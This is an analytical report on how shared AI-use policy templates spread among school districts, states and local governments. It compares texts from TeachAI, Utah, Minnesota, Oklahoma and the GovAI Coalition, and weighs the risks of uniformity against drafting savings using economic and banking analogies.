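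The loss can be small. In one case with three candidates, it was about 4% of total welfare. In an example with three firms, each got about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. If the algorithm is accurate enough, sharing it leaves everyone better off. Under Plackett-Luce, a standard model of ranking errors, sharing does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a tight limit on the welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It does not establish how large the loss could be in other models.

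The model's central mechanism doesn't apply to written AI policies. Firms in the model compete for candidates, so one firm's hire leaves fewer for the other, but a district that adopts EHBD takes nothing from its neighbor. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a good template makes school districts worse off.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also discuss two older worries that apply much better to shared AI policies. One is that a shock can hit every user of a tool at once. A new kind of AI product, for example, might expose the same gap in every copy of a policy. The other is lock-out, in which an applicant whom a shared algorithm undervalues may be rejected by every employer. Similarly, a student who relies on an AI reading aid could find that every nearby district bans it. If districts had different rules, that student might be able to transfer, and the family could point to a district where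 the tool causes no trouble.

### Fast copying and lost experiments

Sharing can also stop people from discovering better rules. Lazer and Friedman's *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007) examined this by simulating 100 problem solvers working on a task with 20 yes-or-no choices. Each solver could see the solutions of those it was connected to, and copied one if it was better than its own. Otherwise, it tried changing one of its own choices and kept the change only if the result improved.

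On a complex problem, the value of one choice depends on several others. A solver can then reach a solution that no single change improves, even though a much better combination exists. When all solvers could see each other's solutions, the whole group quickly copied the best early one and got stuck near it. When each solver saw only its neighbors in a line, good solutions spread slowly, but the group kept more variety and eventually found better ones. On simple problems, where single changes always lead toward the best answer, fast copying did not leave the group stuck.

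A subscription service that sends one AI policy to hundreds of districts resembles the fast network. The choices in a policy also interact. A ban on unapproved tools may work only if the coordinator approves new ones quickly, and quick approval may be safe only if staff know what data they can enter. A district that changes one of these rules alone may see worse results and go back to the template without learning that changing all three would have helped.

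However, the simulated solvers immediately get a score for every solution they can see. School boards have no comparable score for their AI policies. If nobody measures results, districts will learn very little from 1,000 different policies, and the case for independent drafting is much weaker. People may also behave differently from the simulated solvers. Mason and Watts found in a human experiment that faster networks did better even on complex problems. The model therefore supports deliberate trials with shared results more than it supports leaving every district to write its own policy.

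### Bank rules and failures that coincide

Regulators have already tried giving a whole industry common rules through the Basel Accords, international standards for how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. Romano's *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014) argues that an error in these rules contributed to the global financial crisis by encouraging banks around the world to follow similar strategies.

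*Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (Romano, 2019) gives the capital a bank needed before the financial crisis: $80 for a $1,000 business loan, $40 for a $1,000 home mortgage, and $16 for $1,000 of highly rated mortgage-backed securities. The $40 behind one mortgage could therefore support $2,500 of those securities. Banks in many countries held similar assets and sold them at the same time when American house prices fell and borrowers defaulted. The sales pushed prices down further, and accounting rules forced even banks that had not sold to record losses.

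Romano notes that banks held more of these securities, and in more concentrated amounts, than insurers, pension funds, mutual funds or hedge funds. The Basel rules covered only the banks, so this is suggestive, but banks differ from pension funds in many other ways. Banks may also copy one another without any common rule, because a manager who fails along with others attracts less blame and governments are more likely to rescue many failing banks than one. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, also treat the similarity of banks as a neglected risk, and *Appreciating diversity* credits them with the point that banks tend to become alike even without regulation. Romano accepts that herding may happen anyway and argues that the rules gave it a focus. In a lecture covered in the Global Network for Advanced Management's *Is Making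 Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?* (2015), Romano went only as far as saying that with different incentives "maybe the crisis would have been contained in the U.S."

The comparison with AI policies is weakest on how harm spreads. A bank that sells in a panic hurts other banks, but a bad chatbot rule in one district seldom makes a neighboring district's rule worse. Policies could still create a shared risk if they steered adopters to the same product. If a template named one approved chatbot, a data breach at the company that runs it could expose students in hundreds of districts. A rule that requires human review of AI decisions doesn't create this risk, because it leaves the choice of product open. Romano similarly distinguishes rules that favor particular assets from a simple limit on total borrowing, which would not push banks toward the same investments.

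Romano's proposed remedy would keep the common standard but let countries depart from it. Other members would review each proposed departure, monitor its effects and withdraw permission if it increased global risk. Neola's terms, by contrast, discourage local changes. An issuer that reviewed local changes and told other clients how they worked out would keep more of the benefits of experimentation, though this would take lawyers' time.

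### When sharing wins

The more work a failure causes, the more reliable a template has to be. In the example with 1,000 adopters, one template saves 35,600 hours. If each failure takes 500 hours to fix, that saving covers about 71 extra failures, so the template saves time overall until its chance of a flaw reaches about 12%, compared with 5% for separate drafts. If a failure leads to a lawsuit and takes 5,000 hours, the limit falls to about 5.7%, so the template has to be at least nearly as reliable as what adopters would have written themselves.

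Differences in local needs can also cancel out the savings from sharing a template. The template saves an average of 35.6 hours per adopter. If it serves a quarter of adopters badly, the total savings disappear once each of them loses about 142 hours to the poor fit. Those adopters could edit the text or write their own, so the harm is greatest where an issuer's terms or fear of standing out discourages them from doing so. Small rural districts with no one to act as AI coordinator are an obvious group to worry about.

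Fast revision matters more for AI policies than for policies on many other subjects because AI products change quickly. This is a reason to share a template if its issuer watches for problems and adopters apply corrections promptly. If adopters ignore the updates, a template can be worse than separate drafts whose owners feel responsible for maintaining them.

Correlation matters if many failures at once do more harm than the same number spread out. If 1,000 failures are simply 1,000 times as bad as one, only the average number of failures matters, and the template with a 1% chance of a flaw is clearly better than separate drafting. But if harm grows with the square of the number of failures, perhaps because the same few lawyers and technicians must deal with them all, the expected harm is about 2,550 units with separate drafts and 10,000 with that template, even though the template causes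 a fifth as many failures on average.

Using several templates would reduce this risk and still save most of the drafting time. If ten issuers each served 100 adopters, the work would take 8,000 hours in total, a fifth of the time needed for separate drafting. With a 5% chance of a flaw in each text, the standard deviation of the number of adopters with a flawed text would fall from 218 to about 69. This works only if the ten texts have different flaws, which is less likely when issuers distribute one another's work.

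## Text comparisons: schools

Using several issuers spreads the risk of a bad clause only if their texts differ. Public schools are a good place to measure those differences because state education departments and school boards publish so much of their paperwork online.

### How researchers measure shared wording

The simplest method counts the word sequences that two documents share. TeachAI's *Sample Guidance*, a template from a coalition of education and technology groups, opens with "This document guides our students, staff, and school communities". The Utah State Board of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Framework for Utah P-12 Education* (2024) opens with "This document guides Utah students, staff, and school communities". Each opening has nine words and therefore seven three-word sequences. Four are the same in both texts, and the other three contain the word Utah changed.

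Jaccard overlap, which Das and Guha used to compare lists of government AI systems, is the number of items two texts share divided by the number of different items across both. The score ranges from 0 to 1. The two openings share 4 of 10 different three-word sequences, so they score 0.4. They share 8 of 10 different single words, so by that count they score 0.8.

Longer matching sequences are stronger evidence of copying, because two lawyers working separately will rarely write the same ten words in a row. TeachAI's full first sentence has 31 words, and Utah's has 36 because it adds a phrase about local policy at the end. The two share 18 ten-word sequences, so a single copied sentence can produce 18 matches.

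Matching words misses paraphrases, so researchers look for them with sentence embeddings. A language model converts each sentence into a long list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual score is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two lists item by item, adds up the products, and divides the total by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared items. For the toy lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 divided by 5 × 5, or 0.96. Lists that point in exactly the same direction score 1. The score can be badly misleading for rules. "Teachers will use detection software" and "Teachers will not use detection software" may score as very similar because they have the same topic and nearly the same words.

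None of these scores shows who copied from whom. For that, a researcher needs dates, credits or some other trace of a text's history.

### What state guidance covers

*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) compares the guidance of 35 state education departments and Puerto Rico's. The documents total 1,539 pages and range in length from Hawaii's 2 pages to Illinois's 408. Most are nonbinding advice to districts, though the researchers also collected any model policy a state had issued with its guidance.

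Two researchers answered 30 questions about each document, mostly yes-or-no questions such as whether it discusses deepfakes. They agreed on 86.3% of the 1,080 answers. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. After settling their disagreements, they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, answer the same questions as a check. It differed from them on 145 answers, and they decided that it was right about 60. For example, both researchers had missed a passage on manipulated media in Delaware's guidance. At least 5.6% of their settled answers were therefore wrong, and smaller studies without a third reader may contain similar errors.

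The documents are very similar in the main topics they cover. Data privacy, academic integrity and algorithmic bias each appear in 35 of the 36, and the exception every time is New Jersey's three-page text. Preparing students for work appears in 86%, as does personalized learning. Coverage then falls away:

| Topic | Share of documents |
|---|---:|
| Training for educators | 92% |
| Evaluating vendors | 83% |
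| Students with disabilities | 75% |
| Deepfakes | 50% |
| Budgets | 47% |
| Rural or underserved districts | 42% |
| AI companion apps | 22% |
| Tribal or Indigenous communities | 14% |

Memon and colleagues suggest that privacy is a nearly universal topic because federal student-privacy laws give every state something ready-made to cite. If so, much of the agreement would exist even if no state had looked at another's text. Companion apps, chatbots that people use as friends or partners, appear mostly in documents issued or updated in 2026, so their low figure partly reflects the age of the other documents.

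A "yes" in this coding means only that a topic comes up, so two states could get the same codes while giving teachers opposite instructions. According to Ballotpedia's *AI guidance issued by state departments of education*, an online collection that covered 27 states in August 2025, Hawaii and Washington cautioned educators against software that claims to detect AI writing. Mississippi advised using it carefully, and most of the other states did not mention it. Rules on grading differ too. TeachAI's sample lets AI help a teacher grade as long as the teacher stays responsible. Idaho, which is not among the 36 jurisdictions, adopted guidelines in August 2026 that bar educators from grading student work with AI at any level, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Idaho State Board of Education adopts new AI guidelines* (2026).

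Many documents also recommend a task without explaining how to do it. Nearly all recommend training, but Memon and colleagues found little on who should run it, who should attend or when teachers would find the time. The Learning Agency's *What States Get Wrong In Their AI Education Guidance* (2026) similarly complains that some states still leave districts to work out for themselves how to choose products. This vagueness leaves room for local judgment, but it also gives small districts a reason to look for a finished template elsewhere.

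### Do states write for their own students?

Memon and colleagues ran 16 tests of whether states wrote guidance around local needs. If they did, rural states should write more about rural schools, and states with many English learners should write more about those students. Each test ranked the states on one trait and checked whether states whose guidance covered a related topic tended to rank higher or lower than the rest.

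Fifteen tests found no significant difference. States that discussed rural or underserved districts had a lower median rural population than the others (16.6% against 28.1%), but chance could easily explain that gap (p = 0.18). Broadband access, school spending and the party balance in the legislature also did not significantly predict the topics they were paired with.

The exception was Native enrollment, which had a median of 10.3% in states whose guidance discussed tribal or Indigenous communities and 0.4% in the others (p = 0.001). The difference remained significant after a standard correction for running 16 tests, but the paper's abstract doesn't mention it. The five states whose guidance discussed these communities were Montana, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Oregon and Wisconsin. Alaska's guidance did not, even though Alaska Native children make up a large share of the state's students.

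The other tests found no relationship, but they don't rule one out. With only 36 documents, they could miss a moderate effect, and some compare groups of very different sizes. The test of whether higher-spending states discuss training, for instance, compares 33 documents with 3.

Rasheed's *Policy Landscape of Artificial Intelligence in K-12 Education* and McCune and colleagues' *The Fragile Edge of Innovation*, both from 2026, also coded state documents of this kind. According to Memon and colleagues, both studies found that states present AI mainly as a risk to manage rather than a tool to bring into classrooms. Memon's group, though, noticed much urgent language about preparing students for an "AI-driven" future. The findings are compatible, because a document can open with the future of work and still be mostly about cheating and privacy.

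Rasheed also found consistent coverage of ethics and privacy but little attention to equity. Memon and colleagues found that 86% of documents mention equal access to AI, though far fewer discuss which groups might lack it. The difference probably depends on whether a study counts mentions or assesses how fully a document addresses equity. Rasheed attributes the states' shared vocabulary to policy diffusion, but citations and identical wording are better evidence of diffusion.

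### Whom the states cite

Memon and colleagues traced 5,351 references to 328 distinct sources. The most widely cited was FERPA, the federal law on student records, which 29 jurisdictions mentioned. TeachAI and the US Department of Education followed with 28 each. These figures count any mention or link, even in a list of further reading, so they show how well known TeachAI is, not how many states used its text.

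The most cited nonprofits are also not fully independent of one another. After TeachAI, the most cited were Code.org and Digital Promise, with 16 jurisdictions each. Both helped write TeachAI's toolkit, and Code.org also helped launch TeachAI.

Beyond this core, the states share few sources. Two-thirds of the sources (219 of 328) appear in only one state's guidance, and no framework written specifically for AI appears in more than eight states' guidance. The average Jaccard overlap between two states' sources is 0.13. At that level, two states that each cite 19 sources, the median number, would share about four. Those four could simply be FERPA, TeachAI, the Department of Education and COPPA (the law on children's online privacy). States in the same region were no more alike than states far apart, which counts against the idea that education departments mainly copy their neighbors.

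This is evidence against full uniformity, but it covers only the sources that states cite. A state can cite thirty unusual sources and still take its policy section from a common one. A few very long documents may also supply many of the sources that no other document cites.

States also cite one another, though they seldom acknowledge taking specific material. Memon and colleagues counted 61 such citations, made by 21 of the 36 jurisdictions. Of these, 53 were footnotes, reference-list entries or suggestions for further reading. The other 8 were what the researchers call explicit adoptions, in which a state acknowledges taking something specific. Wisconsin, for example, describes some material as "borrowed from" Washington, and North Dakota built on North Carolina's plan for introducing AI.

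The citations cluster on Oregon, Washington and North Carolina, which all published by January 2024. Being early was not enough, however. California published a month after Oregon, and only four states cite it. (Memon helped write Washington's guidance, as the paper discloses.)

Outside organizations influence these documents much more through their publications than by helping to write them. Among the 22 documents that credit anyone, 21 cite a nonprofit but only 7 name one as a contributor. The credits list 565 people. Of the 491 whose employer is known, 43% work for schools or districts and 28% for the state department. Teachers took part in at least 15 states and students in at least 5. No state named parents as contributors, although 83% of the documents address families or mention them as having a stake. Since 14 documents credit nobody, some parents may have helped without being credited.

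### TeachAI's text and the states that used it

Code.org leads TeachAI with four other organizations, including Khan Academy, the World Economic Forum and the testing company ETS. The first edition of TeachAI's toolkit dates to October 2023, according to *AI Guidance for Schools Toolkit* (2023) from PACE, a California research center that helped write the toolkit. Other organizations also directed schools to it. The California School Boards Association promoted it to members in *AI policy guide provides LEAs critical resources*, and the Oregon Department of Education's *Developing Policy and Protocols for the use of Generative AI* (2025) lists it for districts that are writing rules.

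TeachAI's *AI Guidance for Schools Toolkit* (2025) warns that its examples are "not meant to be copied verbatim", but its license lets anyone copy and adapt them for noncommercial purposes if they give credit and publish the result on the same terms. The sample guidance reads much like a finished policy, with seven principles, permitted and prohibited uses, and a promise of annual review. It bars teachers from using tools that claim to detect AI writing, "as their accuracy is questionable", and bars schools from using AI to monitor classrooms to hold teachers accountable. If an assignment allows an AI tool, the school must make that tool available to every student.

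Memon and colleagues report that Wyoming used TeachAI's template word for word and that West Virginia and Utah adapted it. Wyoming's document is closer to a compilation, though. The Wyoming Department of Education's *Guidance for Wyoming School Districts on Developing Artificial Intelligence Use Policy* (2024) credits TeachAI for its seven principles and three-stage planning cycle, Washington for its definitions, and four people for a scale of student AI use. It leaves the rules to each district, where a team of parents, teachers, lawyers and others has to work through a long list of questions.

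The West Virginia Department of Education's *Guidance, Considerations, and Intentions for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that it is adapted from TeachAI's work under the license, and the department takes part in TeachAI as a government agency. The department has also kept revising its text. In March 2025 it added a section on AI companion apps, which TeachAI's sample does not cover.

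Utah's framework stays closest to TeachAI's original but departs sharply from its two rules on detection and monitoring. It tells teachers to "use caution" with AI plagiarism checkers and to treat them as one tool among several. Where TeachAI bans monitoring classrooms, Utah has one sentence requiring AI use to follow state and federal privacy law. Utah also adds a passage on how AI could scan students' messages for signs of distress and alert staff. A similarity score for the two documents would be high, but these few sentences would matter most to a teacher accused of being too harsh or a student accused of cheating.

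TeachAI revised its toolkit in 2025, after Utah had borrowed from it, which probably explains some of the smaller differences between the two texts. For example, Utah's framework mentions "non-native English speakers" where TeachAI's current text has "multilingual learners". Comparing only the latest versions, as Memon and colleagues did, can therefore understate how much a state originally copied.

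Utah's framework has changed little since 2024. The Utah State Board of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Framework for Utah P-12 Education* (2026), a draft from February, adds a glossary, an eighth principle about AI outside school and some advice on AI agents. It keeps two errors from the 2024 version, the misspelling "verfied" and a stray drafting instruction, "Please include the following narrative".

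The strongest evidence of copying is a shared footnote. TeachAI's explanation of generative AI cites the September 25, 2023 version of ChatGPT. The same citation appears beside similar wording in West Virginia's guidance and in both versions of Utah's. No law or shared problem would lead three sets of drafters to cite the same release of a chatbot. TeachAI's *How AI Was Used in This Toolkit* explains that some authors gave chatbots rough sentences to clean up and then edited the results, so a chatbot apparently helped write the explanation that both states give their teachers.

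To check for copying more systematically, Memon and colleagues compared the wording of the states' guidance and TeachAI's. They found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases and 88 shared sentences with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, which is close to verbatim. The phrases overlap, so a copied paragraph of 100 words produces 91 of them. At 300 words a page, the guidance would contain about 460,000 words, and 6,239 is a little over 1% of that. Some matches may also come from quoting the same law. Copying was thus heavy in a few documents, but state guidance as a whole is not a single text.

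TeachAI's sample does not discuss rural districts or tribal communities, and by Memon and colleagues' coding, neither do the documents from Wyoming, West Virginia and Utah. These omissions look like a poor fit for Wyoming in particular. But 21 of the 36 documents do not discuss rural districts, so three documents picked at random would all lack the topic about 19% of the time. The overlap is therefore at most weak evidence that TeachAI's omissions spread with its wording.

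Memon and colleagues call the states' reliance on outside groups "soft" outsourcing, and they suggest that agencies short of time or expertise turn to organizations they trust. This is plausible, but they tested whether a state's resources predicted the topics it covered, not whether poorer or smaller departments copied more text. Without that test, or interviews with the people who wrote the documents, we can only guess at the states' motives.

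### Four templates for school boards

The templates that boards adopt also differ from one another. Two examples come from school boards associations: the Minnesota School Boards Association's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (policy 625, 2026) and the Oregon School Boards Association's (OSBA) *Artificial Intelligence* (policy IKJ, 2024). Two more come from state education departments: the Oklahoma State Department of Education's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Schools* (2025) and the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's model policy.

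| | Minnesota | Oregon | Oklahoma | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 13 lettered entries | None | 4 | 3, each with its source |
| Approval of tools | Committee of staff, students, parents and residents | IT department, for use in class | Technology team evaluates; district publishes a list | Bans unapproved tools but names no approver |
| Student data | No confidential data in any AI tool | Staff may not put identifiable data in any generative AI | Vendors must document privacy; no rule on what users type | Tools may handle only necessary data |
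| Detection software | Only after independent validation, and never as sole evidence | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Review | Procedures every year | No date | Every year | "Often" |

If an AI detector flags a student's essay, under Minnesota's template the teacher should first talk with the student, and the school cannot rely on the detector alone. The other three templates have no such protection, though under Oregon's, teachers are asked to consider whether they can detect AI use "accurately and consistently" before they set rules for homework. A family in a district that adopted Oklahoma's or Ohio's text unchanged would have to rely on the district's general rules about cheating and discipline.

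The templates also differ on student data, so the federal privacy laws that would apply to all four districts evidently leave drafters plenty of choice. Oregon's wording would bar a teacher from entering a student's name into a generative AI product, even one that the district has vetted and signed a contract for. Ohio's wording allows it if the product needs the information and handles it securely. TeachAI's sample takes a middle position and bans confidential data only in unauthorized tools.

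The policies also differ in length and in how much work they require. Oregon's fits on about two pages and leaves most decisions to teachers and the IT department. Minnesota's runs to 14 pages and calls for a committee, a plan, procedures and a process for handling incidents. According to its drafting notes, some districts lack the staff for a committee and could share the work with other districts or pay a vendor. Oklahoma's districts must publish an annual AI impact report and hold an information session for families, which could be a lot of work for a district with one school. Oklahoma's template also includes a statement that the district is not liable for good-faith use or misuse of AI, but a board probably cannot free itself of liability by writing its own policy.

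Minnesota's template shows how one issuer's errors could spread. It defines a category called "Confidential AI" for tools that process confidential data, then forbids entering confidential data in any AI tool. A rule about keeping records cites Article X, which covers vendor contracts, instead of Article XI, which covers records. Another sentence has the district's AI coordinator following developments "in the field of AI persons". Districts that adopt the text without proofreading will copy all three errors. The last could help researchers trace copying, since any policy that repeats it almost certainly came from Minnesota's template.

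The four texts share some sources. Ohio's department took its definition of an AI tool from a sample policy by the state's school boards association, which it credits in a footnote. The department's definition of AI comes from federal law, so another state that quotes the same statute would match Ohio's wording without copying Ohio. Minnesota's template lists TeachAI's toolkit among its resources. It also adopts the "Human-AI-Human" model, in which a person starts and finishes any work done with AI. The model came from Washington, according to Memon and colleagues, and state guidance in Ohio and North Carolina also built on it. Minnesota's coordinator and "AI Use Plan" resemble those in Missouri's policy EHBD. Minnesota's template names neither Washington's guidance nor Missouri's policy as a source, so a study that counted only citations would miss any borrowing from them.

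### From state texts to district rules

All three studies of state guidance leave out the policies that bind students and teachers, which thousands of local boards adopt. A comparison of district texts would show whether boards edit the text they receive and whether districts that receive text from different issuers end up with different rules. It would have to include earlier versions and adoption dates, because wording can be copied several times and lose its attribution.

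The Weber School District (2025) in Utah promises to uphold "honesty, trust, and fairness" and credits only the state's AI framework. Utah took those words from TeachAI, which took them from the International Center for Academic Integrity's list of fundamental values. The incomplete credit hardly matters for a harmless list of virtues, but a bad rule could spread the same way, and a district that found the problem might report it to the wrong organization.

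Matching text also cannot show that anyone follows either policy. The rules Weber's students encounter may reflect the state's framework, their teachers' own views or nothing written, and the policy's text would be the same in each case.

The Utah Legislature (2026) passed a law that will make the state board's model AI policy the default for any district that doesn't adopt its own by the deadline. In a memo on the draft, the Utah State Board of Education describes the model as sample language that leaves room for local decisions. But districts that miss the deadline will get that language unchanged, so the state's drafting will matter most where local officials have paid the least attention to AI policy.

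## Text comparisons: cities, counties and states

The GovAI Coalition, which gives cities and counties a ready-made AI policy, grew out of a purchasing problem in San José. In 2023, city staff asked companies how their products handled privacy and data, and the companies were reluctant to answer. Staff in other governments had the same complaint, so San José proposed that they work together. About 50 agencies attended the first meeting in early November 2023, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. On March 13, 2024, the coalition published templates that any organization could use, including an AI policy and a vendor form called the AI FactSheet.

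### Membership and adoption

The GovAI Coalition grew from over 150 member agencies in March 2024 (GovAI Coalition, 2024) to more than 300 that November (SPUR, *Cities Co-Creating the Future of AI*, 2024) and more than 850 in August 2025 (GovAI Coalition, 2025). In 2026 it had at least 900, including some in Canada, the United Kingdom and Spain (Macasero, *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*).

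None of these figures is a count of adopters. An agency can join to watch product demonstrations or find a contract to reuse, and a nonmember can download the policy. The numbers of members and adopters may differ widely. In June 2024, when it already had well over 150 member agencies, the GovAI Coalition (2024) set a 12-month goal of 100 agencies "adopting some part of our templates". An agency that used only the incident plan would have counted toward the goal. The August 2025 slides report that members have created policies from the templates but give numbers only for contracts and use cases. The coalition asks adopters to upload their policies to a shared repository, so someone with access could make a rough count.

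Even the membership figure is small compared with the number of local governments. Pennsylvania alone has 2,555 municipalities, nearly 90% of them with fewer than 10,000 residents (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026, *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did*). In many of these places, a handful of employees do everything from procurement to payroll. The coalition's policy template assigns duties to a chief information officer, a chief information security officer, a chief AI officer, an attorney's office and a purchasing office. One person may hold several of these roles, but in a small borough that person may also run payroll.

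In 2026 San José's council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit, with a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation to pay for the change. Board members will serve as individuals and no city will have a reserved seat. Macasero reports that the nonprofit plans to earn money from events, training and private-sector sponsorships. The money could pay for regular updates to the templates, but it could also make the coalition more careful about offending AI vendors. The coalition was founded because those vendors were reluctant to answer questions.

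### How the AI FactSheet gives small buyers leverage

San José describes the FactSheet as the "nutrition facts" of an AI system, with the technical details a buyer needs to evaluate it. Vendors are supposed to complete it during a purchase. San José's public inventory includes a system from the company Zabble that identifies contaminants in waste. The system's fact sheet gives its training data and how often its models are updated, according to Route Fifty's *How local governments are keeping AI under control* (2025).

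A common form helps small buyers because a vendor can prepare its answers once for all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor would spend $5,000 documenting its product and expects to make $3,000 from a small city's contract. If only that city asks, the vendor is better off giving up the contract. If ten such cities ask the same questions, the vendor stands to make $30,000 and still spends only $5,000. The cities also save effort, since none of them needs an expert to work out what to ask. But they have this leverage only if they refuse to buy without an answer.

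The results so far are modest. By June 2024, 13 vendors had joined the coalition's registry of FactSheets and 40 more were in the process of joining. The coalition wanted 100 FactSheets within a year, but in slides from August 2025 it reported "50+". The first 13 vendors included Citibot, CivCheck and Wordly but none of the major AI developers, which have much less to lose if a city refuses to buy from them. Cooperative purchasing went better. In 2024 the coalition aimed for up to three shared purchasing agreements, and in the 2025 slides it reported more than 100 contracts submitted, though another slide in the same deck puts the number in its contract hub at "50+".

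The FactSheet also misses AI that arrives without a formal purchase, such as free chatbots and AI features that vendors add to software a city already owns. The template makes the purchasing office responsible for collecting the form, but a clerk who opens a free chatbot never deals with that office. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025) reports, from interviews with 19 city employees, that responsibility was often unclear for acquisitions too cheap to trigger a full review.

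### Template clauses and local clauses

The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, the GovAI Coalition's 2024 template, is meant to be edited. It has bracketed blanks, and a drafter's note tells agencies to replace the sample list of prohibited uses with their own. The coalition's *How to start governing & using AI* repeats this advice and includes a draft email for asking the police and other departments what AI they already use. Under Neola's terms, by contrast, a school district can lose its warranty by adding a sentence.

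Three local policies show how governments write AI rules with and without the template. San José's own policy, *San Jose AI Policy 1.7.12* (2024), took effect that June. The City of Dripping Springs's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025), a draft from a small city in Texas, states that it follows the coalition's model. Missoula County's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025), from Montana, does not mention the coalition and shares little of the template's structure or wording.

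| | Coalition template | San José | Dripping Springs | Missoula County |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles | 8 | The same 8, reordered | 7 of the 8, without Equity | No list |
| Emotion analysis | Banned in the sample list | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Vendor documents | FactSheet required | On the privacy officer's request | No FactSheet clause in the main text | Contracts must allow audits |
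| Reports of harm | To a supervisor and a senior officer | Also to employee relations, within 24 hours | To a supervisor and the IT director, in writing | No rule |
| Named chatbots | None | None | Five approved, DeepSeek banned | Free tools banned, including ChatGPT and Gemini |

San José kept most of the template's wording, which is unsurprising because its staff led the drafting. It kept five of the six sample bans, dropping the one on autonomous weapons. It added a 24-hour deadline for reporting harm and a list of things to settle before retiring a system, such as who will own the data. The city also softened the rule central to the coalition's strategy. Under the template, the purchasing office must require vendors to complete the FactSheet, but San José only requires them to provide technical documentation if the digital privacy officer asks for it.

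Dripping Springs rewrote most of the template in plain language but left some sentences nearly unchanged, such as the one promising AI systems that "deliver precise and dependable outcomes". To fit the template to its own needs, the city took its terms for high-risk systems and a duty to train certain staff every year from Texas law, and gave most of the technical tasks to one IT director.

Other edits in the Dripping Springs text look less deliberate. It keeps the template's long definition of "cognitive behavioral manipulation", but its list of prohibited uses omits the ban that the definition was meant to explain. The summary at the front requires both the IT director and the city administrator to approve emergency use of a new tool, while the policy itself requires only the IT director's approval. The city may have removed the Equity principle for political reasons, in response to state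 law or to simplify the policy, but the text gives no reason.

Filling in the template's blanks is a lighter kind of edit. Culver City, California, lists the template's objectives almost word for word and inserts the numbers of its own email and internet use policies.

Missoula County's policy suggests what a county may write without the template. It covers many of the same topics, including human oversight, privacy, contracts and discipline, so shared topics alone would be poor evidence of copying here too. But local drafting did not make every rule practical. The policy requires a department head or designee to review and approve all AI-generated content. Read literally, that includes every email polished with a chatbot, and busy managers seem unlikely to review them all.

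### Errors and corrections in the coalition's template

The 2024 template mistakenly gives the chief AI officer the duties of a privacy officer and omits the chief privacy officer (CPO) from its list of roles. Later clauses still require staff to report harm to the CPO and the CPO to decide when a system is no longer useful. An agency that filled in the template without noticing the error could direct reports of harm to an officer it does not have. The GovAI Coalition's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) fixed this by giving the CPO a separate role and sending the reports to the chief AI officer. It also added an optional procedure for exceptions, which Dripping Springs adapted. Hansmann described this advantage of a central issuer for corporate law, but here agencies with the old text still have to adopt the correction themselves.

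The update left a second error in place. The template's glossary defines an "AI system" as any system, software, sensor or process that automatically generates outputs such as recommendations or decisions. The definition doesn't require the system to use AI, so an ordinary spreadsheet formula could qualify. San José added the missing words, "that uses AI", to its policy in June 2024. The coalition's 2025 template still lacks them, even though San José leads the coalition. Local corrections evidently do not always make it back into the template, and a correction by an ordinary member would probably be less likely to do so.

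The UNC School of Government's *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* begins its advice to local governments with "Don't just copy and paste." Its author had seen substantially similar terms in policies around the country, some of them impractical, illogical or unnecessary. This is one expert's impression and isn't backed by a count, but the glossary error is a good example of the problem.

### What 21 cities and counties have in common

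In 2025, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights advocacy group, reviewed public AI documents from 21 cities and counties. The Benton Institute's *AI in Local Government* reproduces its five main findings. Local governments drew on federal, state and other local guidance, tied AI use to existing law, tried to reduce risks such as bias, told the public how they used AI, and kept people accountable for decisions.

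The 21 documents have less in common than that list suggests. According to Route Fifty, 14 stress that staff are ultimately responsible for using AI appropriately, and at least a dozen address when staff must disclose their use of it. The examples also differ in strictness. Santa Cruz County in California requires a notice on work that staff produced with AI's help, while Baltimore forbids staff to use generative AI for decisions or public communications unless they check or refine the result.

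Maddy Dwyer, who co-wrote the review, told Route Fifty that localities had largely developed their policies by borrowing language and content from other governments and organizations. Dwyer thought this was helpful because "localities don't have to go at it alone". The review did not report how much text any two documents shared, so it supports the claim that borrowing is common but does not show how much of a typical policy is borrowed. Governments that publish their policies may also be more likely to follow what others publish.

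Some local governments draw on many policies instead of one template. In Washington State, the Municipal Research and Services Center collects policies from the state's cities and counties for others to consult, as described in StateTech's *New Guidance Offers a Blueprint for Local Government AI Governance* (2026). A city that compares several policies sees choices that a single template would not show. Members of the coalition's board also depart from its template. Long Beach bans tools by name, including DeepSeek, Otter.ai and Read AI, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, while the template bans only types of use.

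### Administrative policy, resolution or municipal code

Nearly all of these rules are administrative policies, not local laws. The coalition's template ends with signature lines for the chief information officer and the director of human resources or employee relations, but none for a mayor or council. Culver City's text refers to other administrative policies, and in Missoula County the chief technology officer maintains the policy. Baltimore used an executive order. A council committee in the City of Berkeley, California, recommended *The Berkeley Rule* (2026), a resolution that would endorse ten principles and encourage staff to consider them. Even if the full council passed it, residents would have little to enforce, because the resolution would not require staff to follow the principles.

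Administrative policies are quick to adopt and easy to correct, which is valuable when AI products change every few months. But an official can add or remove a ban with a signature, and residents may never hear about either change. These policies mostly bind the government's own staff and, through contracts, its vendors.

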